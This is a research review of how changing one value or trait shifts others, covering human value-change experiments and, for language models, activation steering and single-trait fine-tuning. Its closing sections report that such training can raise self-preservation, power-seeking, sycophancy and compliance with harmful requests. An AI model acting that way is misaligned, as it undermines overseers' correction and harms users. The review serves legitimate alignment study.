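The ranks from 1 to 16 always have the same total. If one group of values rises by 2.4 places on average, the average falls in the other three must add up to 2.4, or 0.8 each if they fall equally. In the experiment, nearly all of the fall was in the opposed group. As Maio and colleagues point out, the ranking task can't explain why it was concentrated there.

A ranking also can't show whether the opposed values became less important in absolute terms. In an invented example, a student's rating of the promoted values rises by 2 points, her ratings of both unrelated groups rise by 1, and her rating of the opposed values stays the same. Relative to the average rise of 1, the promoted values have gained 1, the unrelated ones have not moved, and the opposed ones have lost 1. This looks like the coherent pattern, although no value has become less important to her and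 both unrelated groups have become more important.

The speed of the change is also puzzling. If opposed values weaken because people repeatedly experience conflicts between them, this should take weeks or months, but the students' rankings changed in one session. The students may instead have adjusted their answers to fit their own ideas about which values belong together. Pakizeh, Gebauer and Maio (2007), in *Basic human values*, had raised this objection to value surveys in general and tried to avoid it by measuring reaction times. When 44 students rated the importance of two values in quick succession, they rated the second faster if it was closely related or opposed to the first than if the two were unrelated. In a further experiment, similarity of meaning did not explain the effect.

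These results suggest that people's memories link opposed values as well as compatible ones, but they do not show that raising one value lowers its opposite. A student who knows that ambition and loyalty often conflict might value loyalty less when she comes to value ambition more, or she might only be keeping her answers to the researcher consistent.

### Other attempts to change values

*Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 25 experiments, only four of which considered change across the whole value system. The review describes no independent repeat of the Cardiff experiment. The closest support comes from Döring and Hillbrink, who showed people scenes from *Into the Wild*, a film about a young man who gives up his possessions and leaves for Alaska. Stimulation, self-direction and universalism, which are neighbours on the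 circle, became more important to viewers, and conservation values became less important. But the film may have promoted all of these changes directly.

Other results don't fit the circle. When four people spent 180 days in a sealed space simulator, benevolence became more important to them while its neighbour, universalism, became less important. With so few people, this could easily be chance. A larger exception comes from Russo, Döring and Barni (2024), who gave Italian secondary-school students tasks meant to encourage helpfulness during the Covid-19 pandemic. Compared with a control group, the students came to care more about conservation values but not about self-transcendence, the obvious target. The researchers suggest that concern for others was easier to express at the time through behaviour that fits conservation values. If so, which values rise together depends partly on circumstances.

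It is also unclear how long spillover lasts. Russo, Danioni and colleagues describe a 30-minute exercise by Arieli and others that raised self-transcendence by 0.53 standard deviations, and the effect was still 0.43 after four weeks. A change in the target value can therefore outlast the session, but Maio and colleagues did not follow up with their students to see whether the changes in other values also lasted.

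### From values to behaviour

In their other four experiments, Maio and colleagues tested whether bringing a value to mind changes what people do. They used priming, which means exposing people to words or images that make an idea more active in memory. Some students unscrambled sentences that contained value words, and others memorised lists of such words. Control groups did the same with neutral words, such as names of furniture or colours.

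In one test of behaviour, students had to work with a leaky pen and sticky crayons, and the researchers recorded how soon they asked for a new pen or used the cleaning wipes. In another, students answered quiz questions and said which answers they would like to learn more about.

| Students | Behaviour | After priming its own values | Control | After priming opposed values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
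| 116 | Denying one's faults (lower = more modest) | 109.6 (tradition) | 116.6 | 121.4 (stimulation) |
| 58 | Cleaning up early (1 to 4) | 3.21 (security) | 2.84 | 2.30 (self-direction) |
| 60 | Share of unknown answers students wanted to learn about | 0.46 (self-direction) | 0.36 | 0.24 (security) |
| 107 | Success at a word search (standard deviations) | 0.71 (achievement) | −0.17 | −0.54 (benevolence) |
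| 107 | Time volunteered for unpaid research (standard deviations) | 0.85 (benevolence) | −0.13 | −0.73 (achievement) |

Every row follows the predicted order, but several differences are statistically weak. In the cleaning and quiz experiments, the two primed groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the control group on the usual two-sided test. In the first experiment in the table, priming significantly affected how far students denied their faults, but not how highly they rated their good qualities. None of the four experiments primed unrelated values, so they could not test whether unrelated behaviour stays the same.

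Priming may not be reliable. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Priming Behavior*, combined 351 studies and found an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations, which remained after several corrections for missing negative results. Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, reply that these corrections are imperfect if the published studies are badly biased. They collected 70 attempts to repeat earlier experiments as closely as possible. Of the 18 attempts that involved an original researcher, 12 succeeded. None of the 52 attempts by independent teams did, and their average effect was 0.002, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.03. These repeats are better evidence because researchers who copy an existing method have less freedom to choose an analysis that gives a positive result.

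Two tests are more directly relevant to values. Harris, Coburn and colleagues (2013) tried to replicate the achievement-priming experiments by Bargh and others that Maio and colleagues had modelled their word search on. Priming had no effect in the first of their two attempts, which had 98 participants. *Two pre-registered priming studies to unpackage value and behavior correlations* tried several established methods on a large online sample and a sample of the general population, and found no strong and consistent effect on values or behaviour. According to Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026), priming theorists have largely abandoned this line of research.

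The four priming experiments therefore add little evidence that changing one value shifts related values coherently. The doubts about them don't apply to the ranking experiment, in which the researchers promoted the values openly.

### Value change in ordinary life

Bardi and colleagues studied how values change when no researcher is trying to change them. They surveyed four groups twice: 811 secondary-school students in and around Germany, nine months apart; 129 British university students, a year apart; another 119 British students, three months apart; and 135 Australian adults, two years apart. They calculated how much each person's values had risen or fallen, then drew a map for each group that placed two values close together if they tended to rise or fall together in the same people.

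The maps resembled the Schwartz circle, though none matched it perfectly. Bardi and colleagues tested the match by forcing each map to keep the circle's four broad groups separate and checking how much worse it then fitted the data. They measured fit by stress, where 0 is perfect and 0.20 is fair. For the school students, stress rose only from 0.068 to 0.074. It rose most, from 0.15 to 0.23, for the students surveyed after three months. In that group, those who came to care more about stimulation tended to care less about hedonism, its neighbour on the circle. Universalism and benevolence also swapped places in three of the four maps.

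Although the same people were surveyed over time, this is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment, because a common cause, such as joining a strict church, could make someone value both tradition and conformity more. Measurement error can also produce the pattern. Someone who answers the survey on a day when rules annoy her may rate both obedience and politeness lower than usual, so the two will appear to have changed together. Bardi and colleagues acknowledge that some of the changes may have been temporary fluctuations.

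The scoring forced trade-offs here too. In three of the studies, Bardi and colleagues subtracted each person's average rating from their scores, so each person's changes added up to zero. If ten changes must add up to zero and are otherwise unrelated, any two of them will correlate at −1/9, or about −0.11. In the fourth study, people picked the most and least important values from a series of short lists, which also measures only relative importance. So these studies, like the ranking experiment, can't show that opposed values fell in absolute terms. But the scoring doesn't explain why the values that moved in opposite directions tended to be on opposite sides of the circle.

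Comparing people before and after a sudden event comes closer to an experiment. Bardi and Goodwin cite a study that compared matched groups of Finnish school and university students before and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Those surveyed afterwards valued security more and stimulation less, as the circle predicts, though security later returned to its earlier level. However, the attacks may have made stimulation less appealing directly, independently of any effect on the desire for security.

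If conflicts between values push people towards coherence, people with the least coherent values should change them the most. *Value Incoherence Precedes Value Change* (Daniel, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) found this in 13 samples totalling 7,126 children and adolescents. The link between incoherence and change was stronger when coherence was measured against the usual pattern in a child's own sample than against Schwartz's circle. But careless answers could also produce this link, as they could in Dalege and van der Does's surveys.

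### What to expect from a coherent agent

If a coherent agent's values change as people's do, promoting one value should raise compatible values the most, unrelated values less or not at all, and opposed values the least. The ranking experiment and the long-term surveys both show this order, so it is the best-supported prediction. But the evidence that one change causes the others comes mainly from 166 students at one university.

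Whether opposed values should fall outright is much less certain, because nearly all the evidence is about relative importance. It is also unclear how smoothly the effect should fade with distance around the circle, because the ranking experiment compared only four broad groups of values and the more detailed maps often had neighbouring values in the wrong order. An agent that came to care more about universalism but not benevolence would depart from the circle, as some people in these studies did.

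## What happens to a model's other values when one is steered through its internal activity?

Steering a language model toward one value can shift its other values in roughly the order of the Schwartz circle. This depends partly on how the researcher builds the steering vector. It is unclear whether opposed values fall or only rise less than the rest.

### Two ways to build a steering vector

As explained earlier, the most common steering vector is an average difference in activations. One for tradition can come from questions that each have two answers, one that expresses tradition and one that doesn't:

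v = average of (activations with the tradition answer − activations with the other answer)

Real activations are lists of thousands of numbers, but two numbers are enough to show the arithmetic. If the activations average (5, 2) for the tradition answers and (3, 3) for the others, subtracting the second average from the first gives the vector (2, −1). With a multiplier of 3, steering adds (6, −3) to the activations while the model works on a new question. The subtraction removes what the two sets of answers share, such as the topics of the questions, but keeps any average difference between them, including those unrelated to tradition.

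The alternative is to choose the vector by its effect on the model's answers. An algorithm starts with some vector and repeatedly adjusts it so that adding it makes the model more likely to give the tradition answer and less likely to give the other one. Abootorabi and colleagues point out that any direction that changes the answer meets this criterion, whether or not the model normally represents tradition that way.

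### Comparing the vectors with the circle

Abootorabi and colleagues compared four methods based on activation differences with three that work from the output. In the first group, contrastive activation addition (CAA) adds the average difference described above. Sparse activation steering (SAS) first represents the activations as a large set of features, few of which are active at once. SphericalSteer rotates the activations toward the vector instead of adding it, and ODESteer moves them in a series of small steps. In the second group, OPT and BiPO optimise a vector directly, while COLD-Steer estimates how one training step would change the activations.

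The benchmark contains 26,428 examples covering 20 values. Each example has a question, a value, an answer that expresses the value and an answer that is neutral about it. Psychological questionnaires supplied 911 of the examples. The rest came from arguments that people had already labelled with the values they appeal to, taken from sources such as religious texts, newspaper editorials and political discussions. A language model wrote the neutral answers for the argument-based examples. The researchers checked 100 generated examples by hand and judged 89% valid.

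For each method, the researchers built 20 vectors and subtracted the average of all 20 from each one. This removes anything the vectors share, such as a difference between human and machine writing. They compared the cosine of the angle between each pair of vectors with the theoretical similarity, cos(k × 18°) for values k steps apart. The table shows the rank correlation between the measured and theoretical similarities across all 190 pairs, which would be 1 if the pairs were in the predicted order and about 0 if there were no relation. "Gain" is the rise, in percentage points, in how often the model picks the answer that expresses the target value.

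| Method | Qwen3.5-9B: match | Gain | Match after instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 8B: match | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS (difference) | 0.51 | 10.0 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 19.9 |
| CAA (difference) | 0.46 | 11.7 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 17.6 |
| SphericalSteer (difference) | 0.40 | 9.4 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 17.6 |
| ODESteer (difference) | 0.27 | 9.7 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 6.6 |
| BiPO (output) | 0.12 | 8.9 | −0.01 | 0.11 | 6.3 |
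| OPT (output) | 0.11 | 9.6 | 0.06 | −0.05 | 6.0 |
| COLD-Steer (output) | 0.03 | 5.5 | −0.06 | −0.04 | 7.5 |
| No steering | 0.22 | – | 0.13 | 0.24 | – |

On Alibaba's Qwen model, OPT and BiPO changed the target value nearly as much as the difference-based methods did, but their vectors hardly matched the circle. On Llama, three of the four difference-based methods had more than twice the gain of any output-based method. Weak vectors may be noisy, so this difference in strength could explain some of the gap in match. ODESteer, the fourth difference-based method, is evidence against that explanation, because its gain was as small as those of the output-based methods and its vectors still matched the circle at 0.31.

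The pattern also holds for Moral Foundations Theory, another account of what people care about besides Schwartz's, which puts care and equality in one family and loyalty, authority, purity and proportionality in another. Difference-based vectors were more alike for values in the same family than for values in different families, while output-based vectors showed no consistent pattern.

### How strong is the match?

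A correlation of 0.51 is moderate, and means that the circle accounts for about a quarter of the variation in how similar the vectors are. Abootorabi and colleagues report a probability below 1 in 10 trillion that a correlation this strong would arise by chance, but their test understates the uncertainty because it treats the 190 pairs as independent observations when they all come from the same 20 vectors.

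Some of the match may arise because different values' vectors were built from the same examples. The source dataset has 9,324 arguments, which yielded 25,517 examples, so each argument was used for almost three values on average. An argument for keeping a religious holiday might count toward both tradition and conformity, and the two vectors would then be similar partly because they came from the same text. The researchers rebuilt the vectors, favouring arguments with only one label. On Qwen, the match fell from 0.51 to 0.31 for SAS and from 0.46 to 0.32 for CAA. On Llama, the match for CAA fell only from 0.50 to 0.43. About half of the arguments they used this time still had several labels, so using only single-label arguments might lower the figures further.

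Abootorabi and colleagues note that the match without steering also fell, from 0.22 to 0.12 on Qwen, and suggest that this was partly because the sample changed. But they calculated this match from the same examples, so shared arguments could have inflated it too. The difference between the two groups of methods still held in this check, as it did with a fresh set of examples and with every question and answer reworded.

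Within a family of models, the match increases with size. For CAA, it rises from 0.25 in the smallest Qwen3.5 model tested (0.8 billion weights) to 0.46 in the largest (9 billion), and from 0.13 to 0.41 between Google's Gemma 3 models with 1 billion and 12 billion weights. Across families, size predicts the match poorly. Gemma 4, with 31 billion weights, scores 0.38, less than a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion. These figures need some caution because CAA's score on Llama 3.1 8B is 0.37 in the comparison of models and 0.50 in the comparison of methods. This unexplained difference is about as large as the one between the Qwen3.5 models with 2 billion and 9 billion weights.

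Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, weakened the match for every method, with the best falling from 0.51 to 0.33. The researchers made this comparison on only one model, but the lower figure is more relevant to chatbots, which are instruction-tuned. The structure does not disappear after instruction tuning, however. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2025) built difference vectors for Schwartz's ten values from instruction-tuned models' answers to real users' questions, and found relations between the vectors that resembled those in the theory.

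### Do the other values move?

Similar vectors are closer to static than to dynamic constraint. To see what steering does, Abootorabi and colleagues measured how much steering toward each of 20 values changed the model's choice of answers expressing each of the others. The resulting 20 × 20 matrix has 380 off-diagonal entries. Some spillover is almost automatic, because if the vectors for tradition and conformity point in similar directions, adding one also adds some of the other.

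The researchers centred the matrix by subtracting its row and column averages, then calculated a transfer score:

transfer score = average over the 380 entries of (centred change × cos(k × 18°))

In an invented example, steering toward tradition raises conformity to rules by 9 points, power by 5 and stimulation by 2. The average rise across all values is 5, and every value is equally easy to raise, so only that average needs subtracting. The centred changes are +4, 0 and −3. Multiplying them by 0.95, 0 and −0.81 gives 3.80, 0 and 2.43, and the average of these three products is a score of about 2.1. If stimulation had risen by 8 and the overall average were still 5, its centred change would be +3 and the score would drop to about 0.5.

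The difference-based methods scored well on this measure, and the output-based ones scored close to zero. A second measure tested only whether the changes declined with distance around the circle, regardless of their size. It is a finer test of distance than the Cardiff ranking experiment. Difference-based methods scored between 0.33 and 0.83 on Qwen and between 0.43 and 0.99 on Llama, where 1 is a perfectly ordered decline. Output-based methods scored between 0.08 and 0.20 on Qwen and below zero on Llama.

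It is harder to tell whether a vector's match with the circle makes its spillover orderly. Across the 14 combinations of method and model, the transfer score correlated at 0.84 with the match, but also at 0.78 with the gain on the target value. The score also rewards larger changes, so a stronger vector can score higher without matching the circle better. On a measure based only on rank order, the match had a clearer advantage over the gain.

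### Did opposed values fall?

Abootorabi and colleagues conclude that steering with the better vectors suppresses opposed values, but the centred scores can't establish this. In the worked example, stimulation counted as suppressed although it rose by 2 points. The researchers report only centred scores for transfer, even in the appendix. The Cardiff rankings had a similar limitation. A transfer score near zero is also ambiguous, because the spillover could have been either very small or large and disorderly.

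Raw changes in another experiment suggest that several values can rise together. In *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an existing steering method on a Llama model with 8 billion weights. Steering toward achievement also noticeably raised power, its neighbour on the circle, along with stimulation and values from other broad groups. Their measure of "leakage" treats every fall as zero, so it cannot show how often opposed values fell. Still, such spillover would look more orderly after centring than before.

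Another problem with Abootorabi and colleagues calling the spillover "human-consistent" is that they compared the models with a theory, not with people whose values had changed. Their version of the circle spaces the values evenly and includes one, objectivity, that is not among Schwartz's 19. They acknowledge that questionnaires reproduce the circle only approximately. A group of people scored in the same way would not reach 1 either, and since we don't know what they would score, we can't tell from the model's 0.51 whether it is more or less orderly than they are.

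### Inferring the links from a model's answers

In *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) inferred which values affect which from the models' behaviour, instead of assuming that values form a circle. Two small models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama3-8B-IT, answered yes-or-no questions about 17 values, once without a role and once in each of 100 invented roles with a name, gender, job and personality type. The researchers repeated this 25 times, each time amplifying a different internal feature a hundredfold, which gave 2,525 sets of scores per model. A causal-discovery algorithm then used the associations among the scores to draw arrows from one value to another.

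They then tested the graph's arrows on 25 new roles and on questions they had held back. If the arrows are right, then when one value changes, the values downstream of it should change more often than the others. For comparison, they ran the same test on a reference graph based on Schwartz's theory. The table shows how often other values changed.

| Model and method | Model's own graph: downstream | Other values | Reference graph: downstream | Other values |
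|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, roles | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Gemma, internal features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Llama, roles | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Llama, internal features | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

The models' own graphs predicted side effects better than the reference graph in every case, though roughly half of the values not predicted to change still did. The values that the reference graph marked as downstream changed less often than the rest.

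Kang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the models' values are structured differently from people's. But GPT-4o generated the reference graph from a prompt asking for causal links based on Schwartz's theory and common sense. Many of the 17 "values" are not part of that theory, and some, such as anxiety disorder and positive coping, are not values in the ordinary sense. The result therefore shows that GPT-4o made poor predictions about two other models, and it provides little evidence about how values affect one another in people.

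The graph's arrows may not show causal effects either. A role can change several values directly, and the algorithm could mistake the resulting association for an effect of one value on another. The test also counts changes in either direction, so a graph would score the same whether a linked value rose or fell. The study shows that side effects in these models were partly predictable, but not that they were coherent.

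### Asking for several values at once

Prompts provide better evidence about direction. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) told models to answer as someone who strongly or slightly values something, or strongly or slightly rejects it. To score each answer, they had another model rank it against texts of known intensity. They reported the raw change from the model's usual answer.

When the researchers asked models to express two similar values, the effects roughly added up. When the two values were opposed, models tended to express one at the expense of the other. Telling models to reject both opposed values did not lower them equally. For example, when told to reject conformity and hedonism, models often lowered one sharply while the other barely changed or rose slightly.

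The researchers also gave instructions about five values at once, strongly favouring one and strongly rejecting another. The strongly favoured value dominated. When it was universalism, an instruction to reject the neighbouring value, benevolence, usually brought benevolence only to about neutral. Conformity could fall even when the instruction was to increase it slightly. This was an absolute fall, which the centred scores cannot show, but with five instructions in the prompt it is hard to be certain that universalism caused it.

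A prompt names the target values, so the model can draw on its training data about how people with those values talk. These results may therefore show only that models can portray a person with coherent values, not that changing one value shifts others the prompt didn't mention. Kim and colleagues also tried steering through activations, but found that it gave limited control.

A few of the models, including Claude 4 Sonnet, showed almost as much benevolence and universalism even when told to strongly reject them. Promoting power in such a model would probably not lower these values either, so finding no drop would be weak evidence that the model's values are unconnected.

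### Side effects on personality traits

In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built difference-based vectors for both ends of the "Big Five" personality traits, such as nervous and calm or careless and dependable, and added them to the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A second model scored the answers from 0 to 100. The table shows the raw scores when they steered only toward nervousness.

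| Multiplier | Nervousness | Carelessness |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 6.6 | 1.9 |
| 0 (no steering) | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 96.8 | 18.2 |

At the highest steering strength, nervousness rose by 83.8 points and carelessness by 15.4, or 18% as much. At half that strength, carelessness rose 24% as much as nervousness. This share depends even more on the scale than on the steering strength. In log-odds, which stretch the ends of the scale, it is 38% at the highest strength and 81% at half strength. Spillover that looks small in points can therefore look large in log-odds, even though the model's answers are the same.

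Steering also spilled over between agreeableness and extraversion, which Feng and colleagues consider independent. Steering toward compassion raised agreeableness by about 5.3 points per unit of the multiplier and extraversion by 0.6, or 11% as much. The spillover from nervousness to carelessness was only about twice that proportion. However, agreeableness started at 91 and had little room to rise, which inflates the 11%.

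The connections between traits in a model may also reflect stereotypes more than how traits occur together in people. The vectors for outgoing and careless had a cosine of 0.64, which Feng and colleagues attribute to associations in the text the model learned from. But in *ActTraitBench* (2026)'s human questionnaire data, more extraverted people tended to describe themselves as more conscientious, with a correlation of 0.39. If steering a model to be outgoing also made it careless, the change would match the model's own associations but not the human pattern.

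Similar vectors also do not always have similar side effects. The vectors for nervous and careless had a cosine of 0.60, yet they had opposite effects on a test of harmful requests. The model gave unsafe responses to 25.3% of the requests without steering, 29.1% when steered toward carelessness, and 21.1% when steered toward nervousness.

Side effects can also add up. The vector for nervousness raised carelessness by 7.7 points and the vector for inventiveness raised it by 0.7; together, they raised it by 8.4. This matters for systems such as the one in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), which fits a model to a user by adding the vectors for several values.

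### Is the coherence in the model or in the method?

On Qwen, Abootorabi and colleagues found that two methods of steering toward the same value had similar success but different side effects, so orderly spillover cannot be a property of the model alone. They explain this by saying that the model already arranges values roughly as the circle does, that difference-based vectors follow this arrangement, and that optimised vectors take a shortcut to the right answer. The unsteered activations' partial match with the circle supports this. Shared examples are not a complete explanation, because the output-based methods learned from the same examples and their vectors still did not match the circle.

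A rough human parallel is a student who is paid to put tradition at the top of a list. The student will do so without caring any more about obedience, but might care more about it if persuaded that tradition matters.

A vector's effects also depend on how researchers collect the contrasting answers. Han and colleagues built one set of vectors from answers the models gave without being told what to value, and another from answers to prompts that named a value. The two sets overlapped, but the second had an extra component that made models follow instructions more closely, even in unrelated tasks such as translation. A vector for tradition built from prompted answers could therefore raise conformity by making the model more obedient, rather than through any link between the two values.

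More selective steering can reduce spillover into other values. Yang and colleagues used a classifier to find the individual units in the network that most strongly supported or opposed a value, and changed only those. This raised the target value more than the existing methods did and reduced spillover on average. The spillover that remained was mostly into related values. Some spillover may be unavoidable, however. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), forcing the vectors for different traits to be fully independent made them much less effective, which suggests that the parts they share help to produce each trait.

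Researchers also choose how strongly to steer. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered a Llama model toward 50 behaviours. As they increased the steering strength, the target behaviour typically became stronger and then weaker, while the answers became steadily less fluent and relevant. At high strengths, an apparent change in another value may just result from a judge scoring broken text.

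Even successful steering may not be much like a change in a person's values. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) distinguishes an edit that the model uses in its later calculations from one that only pushes it toward a particular output. Only the first kind of edit would be comparable to a person reasoning from a new priority. The effect can also be fragile. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), a personality description in the prompt consistently overrode the steering vector.

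## When a model is trained on one trait, which other traits move?

Training a language model on one trait usually shifts many others, on average by about a quarter as much as the trained trait. These shifts only loosely resemble how traits correlate in people, and many of them occur regardless of which trait is trained. The most detailed evidence comes from Hunter and colleagues, who targeted 24 traits one at a time and measured all 24 after each attempt.

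### The traits, models and test questions

The 24 traits are dispositions rather than values in Schwartz's sense. Some come from research on human personality, such as agreeableness, neuroticism and narcissism. Others are moral outlooks, such as a preference for fixed rules, and others are safety concerns, such as power-seeking and compliance with harmful requests. Claiming to be sentient and claiming to be superintelligent apply mainly to machines.

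The researchers used three models. Qwen3.5-9B is a chat assistant, Qwen3.5-9B-Base is the same model before its training as an assistant, and Nemotron-3-Super-120B is a much larger model from Nvidia. They pushed the models toward each trait with system prompts, examples in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, though only Qwen3.5-9B received all four. They excluded 24 of the 240 attempts to raise a trait because those attempts barely changed it. They also fine-tuned each model toward the low end of seven traits.

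Each trait has at least 100 test questions of its own. An AI judge, GPT-5.6-luna, decides whether a reply gives any evidence about the trait and, if so, scores it from 0 to 100. The researchers checked that the judge gave no score to irrelevant replies. The screening described earlier removed a question only if its high and low example answers differed sharply on more than one unintended trait, so a question that overlapped with just one could still pass.

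Spillover is again the score after an intervention minus the score before it, in log-odds. Hunter and colleagues first turn the judge's score s into a proportion, q = (s + 0.5) ÷ 101, which is never exactly 0 or 1. They then average the log-odds, ln(q ÷ (1 − q)), over the test questions and divide by σ. Here σ measures how much the log-odds for that trait vary across replies from the model and all its altered versions. For example, if every reply went from 50 to 80 on trait B, the log-odds would rise from 0 to 1.37. With an invented σ of 2, the spillover would be 0.68. All effects reported below from this study are in these units.

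### How far do other traits move, and how predictably?

In the median run, the other traits moved 0.27 times as far as the target. This ratio ranged only from 0.20 to 0.31 across methods and models, and the other traits tended to move more when the target did. However, the ratio counts movement in any direction, so it includes random error and any shift that would have happened with a different target. It therefore doesn't measure how much of a change passes to related traits.

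Hunter and colleagues then compared ways of predicting the side effects of supervised fine-tuning. The table shows how well each method ranked them, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

| Forecast based on | Rank correlation with actual spillover |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning in the other two models | 0.71 |
| System prompts in the same model | 0.58 |
| Average effect of fine-tuning on other targets (drift) | 0.58 |
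| Reinforcement learning in the same model | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's prediction, with no theory supplied | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on neutral examples | 0.34 |
| Correlations between human traits | 0.32 |
| The model's prediction of its own changes | 0.24 |
| The reverse effect, of B on A | 0.18 |

The agreement between models is the strongest sign of order, but all three models were trained on the same example answers, so the order may come partly from those examples. System prompts contain no example answers, yet their side effects agreed even more closely across models, at 0.83. Shared examples therefore can't be the only reason the models respond alike, though the models were also given the same prompts.

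The weaker agreement between methods is a problem for any simple account of linked traits. If raising narcissism changed other traits through fixed links inside the model, the method used to raise it should matter little. Yet the side effects of reinforcement learning predicted those of fine-tuning only at 0.42. Those of putting examples in the prompt predicted them at 0.67 in the base model and at 0.16 in the assistant made from it. Part of the difference could be noise, because the researchers ran each combination of trait, method and model only once. Without repeats, nobody knows how well one run would predict another of the same combination, so the best accuracy any forecast could reach is also unknown.

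### A forecast from human personality

To make a forecast from human psychology, Hunter and colleagues matched each trait to its nearest human counterpart and listed correlations from published research. For example, people who are honest and humble tend to be less narcissistic (a correlation of about −0.40) and less spiteful (about −0.45). Claude Opus 5.5 used this list to rate each trait on six broad factors, such as empathy and rule-following. It then predicted an effect for every pair:

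predicted effect of A on B = 0.8 × similarity of A and B on the six factors × r(A) × r(B)

The similarity is a cosine, and each r is a reliability weight, which is below 1 for traits with a weak human counterpart. For example, two traits with a similarity of 0.9 and weights of 1 and 0.7 would have a predicted effect of 0.8 × 0.9 × 1 × 0.7 = 0.50.

Over 1,909 measurements from 83 fine-tuning runs, these predictions correlated with the actual side effects at 0.32, with nearly the same figure in each model. For the pairs listed as most strongly linked in people, the correlation was 0.41, though this comes from only 58 measurements. The researchers describe 0.32 as roughly half of the predictable signal, because side effects in the three models correlate with one another at about 0.69. Measured as variation explained, the share is closer to a fifth (0.32² is 0.10, and 0.69² is 0.48).

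Claude's forecast was about equally good when it wasn't told to use human relations between traits, so those relations may not explain why the forecast worked. The list also included human evidence for only 27 of the 276 possible pairs, so most predictions depend on Claude's own ratings. Two of the best-studied human traits are largely missing as targets, because fine-tuning failed to raise neuroticism in any of the three models and raised agreeableness only in the base model.

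The forecast was much better for some traits than for others. Its correlation with the observed changes was between 0.49 and 0.71 for narcissism, power-seeking, claims of superintelligence and compliance with harmful requests, but −0.14 for self-preservation. The forecast also missed some large effects. For example, training a model to sound certain lowered its agreeableness by 2.2, but the forecast change was about zero.

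A second comparison, in *The Illusion of Debiasing* (Feng, Fang and Evans, 2026), used data from people directly. The researchers prompted three models to score high or low on one of six personality traits and gave them a standard 100-item questionnaire. They divided the change in each of the other traits by the change in the target, then compared this ratio with the corresponding slope among 25,914 people. When the prompt lowered the target, the pattern of side effects resembled the human one moderately well, with a cosine of about 0.55 in all three models. When it raised the target, the patterns were no longer similar, with cosines of −0.29 for GPT-4o-mini, −0.11 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and about zero for Llama 3.1 8B. Some of this difference may arise because a model that already scores high on a trait has little room to increase, and dividing by a small change magnifies any error.

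Feng, Fang and Evans also estimated a ceiling on how closely a model can be expected to match people, which the forecast from human psychology lacks. They compared all the correlations between traits across five countries and regions, and the human groups matched one another at only 0.56. DeepSeek's correlations matched the human ones at 0.43 and Llama's at 0.06. A model can therefore score well below 1 and still be nearly as similar to people as one group of people is to another. Other models exaggerate the human pattern. In *Persona Jailbreaking in Large Language Models* (2026), prompts that changed extraversion produced a correlation with openness of 0.94, compared with 0.43 in people.

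### Three groups of traits

Hunter and colleagues also looked for groups of traits that tended to rise and fall together, without starting from human psychology. They treated the altered versions of each model, 73 to 89 per model, as a population and applied factor analysis, the method psychologists use to find broad dimensions in personality questionnaires. They included 19 traits and found three factors, whose names in the table are shorthand. The loadings, from −1 to 1, show how closely each trait follows its factor.

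| Factor | Traits that rise together | Traits that fall as the others rise |
|---|---|---|
| Grandiosity | Narcissism (0.86), claiming superintelligence (0.85), taste for risk (0.83), power-seeking (0.81), sycophancy (0.73), claiming sentience (0.54), acquiring resources (0.51) | None |
| Care | Agreeableness (0.88), caring about the user (0.83), caring about animals (0.59), virtue ethics (0.50) | Punitiveness (−0.68), spitefulness (−0.44), neuroticism (−0.43) |
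| Integrity | Honesty and humility (0.92), cooperation (0.78), rule-based ethics (0.75) | None |

The factors were nearly the same in all three models. On a scale where 1 means identical, every factor matched its counterparts in the other models at 0.92 or more, while shuffled data rarely exceeded 0.58. The researchers had first subtracted the average spillover for each method, so a shift common to all targets can't have produced the factors. The factors are therefore the study's best evidence that some traits move together.

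The care factor makes sense by human standards, since kindness and concern for others rise while spite and harshness fall. The grandiosity factor is harder to assess. Narcissism and power-seeking go together in people, and people sometimes flatter for selfish reasons, which might explain why sycophancy is part of the same factor. But people who are honest and humble tend to be less narcissistic, and in the models these traits belong to separate factors. The method exaggerates that separation because it keeps the factors uncorrelated. Self-preservation fits none of the three factors, although the researchers had expected it to go with power-seeking.

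The number of groups, three, is uncertain because the usual test supports four factors for Nemotron, and only one or two for any model if the analysis is limited to fine-tuning that raised a trait. The groups also depend on the judge, which could count the same boastful tone toward several traits. When Claude Haiku 5.5 rescored 1,200 replies, its scores correlated with the original ones at 0.92 overall and 0.69 to 0.95 for individual traits. This rules out many careless errors but not a bias that both AI judges share, and the researchers only spot-checked the scores against human ratings.

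### Harmless targets with harmful side effects

Training on several traits that sound harmless raised worrying ones in all three models. Training a model to claim sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10, the largest such effect. Chua and colleagues (2026) had earlier found that models trained this way make other related claims about themselves. A taste for risk raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.65, rule-based ethics raised self-preservation by 0.57, and virtue ethics raised spitefulness by 0.56.

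Fine-tuning on cooperation had the strangest effects. It raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 and punitiveness by 0.62, and lowered agreeableness and caring about the user by 0.52 each. The forecast from human psychology was wrong about the direction of all four effects. Perhaps a model that learns to be cooperative complies with more requests, but this wouldn't explain why it also became harsher.

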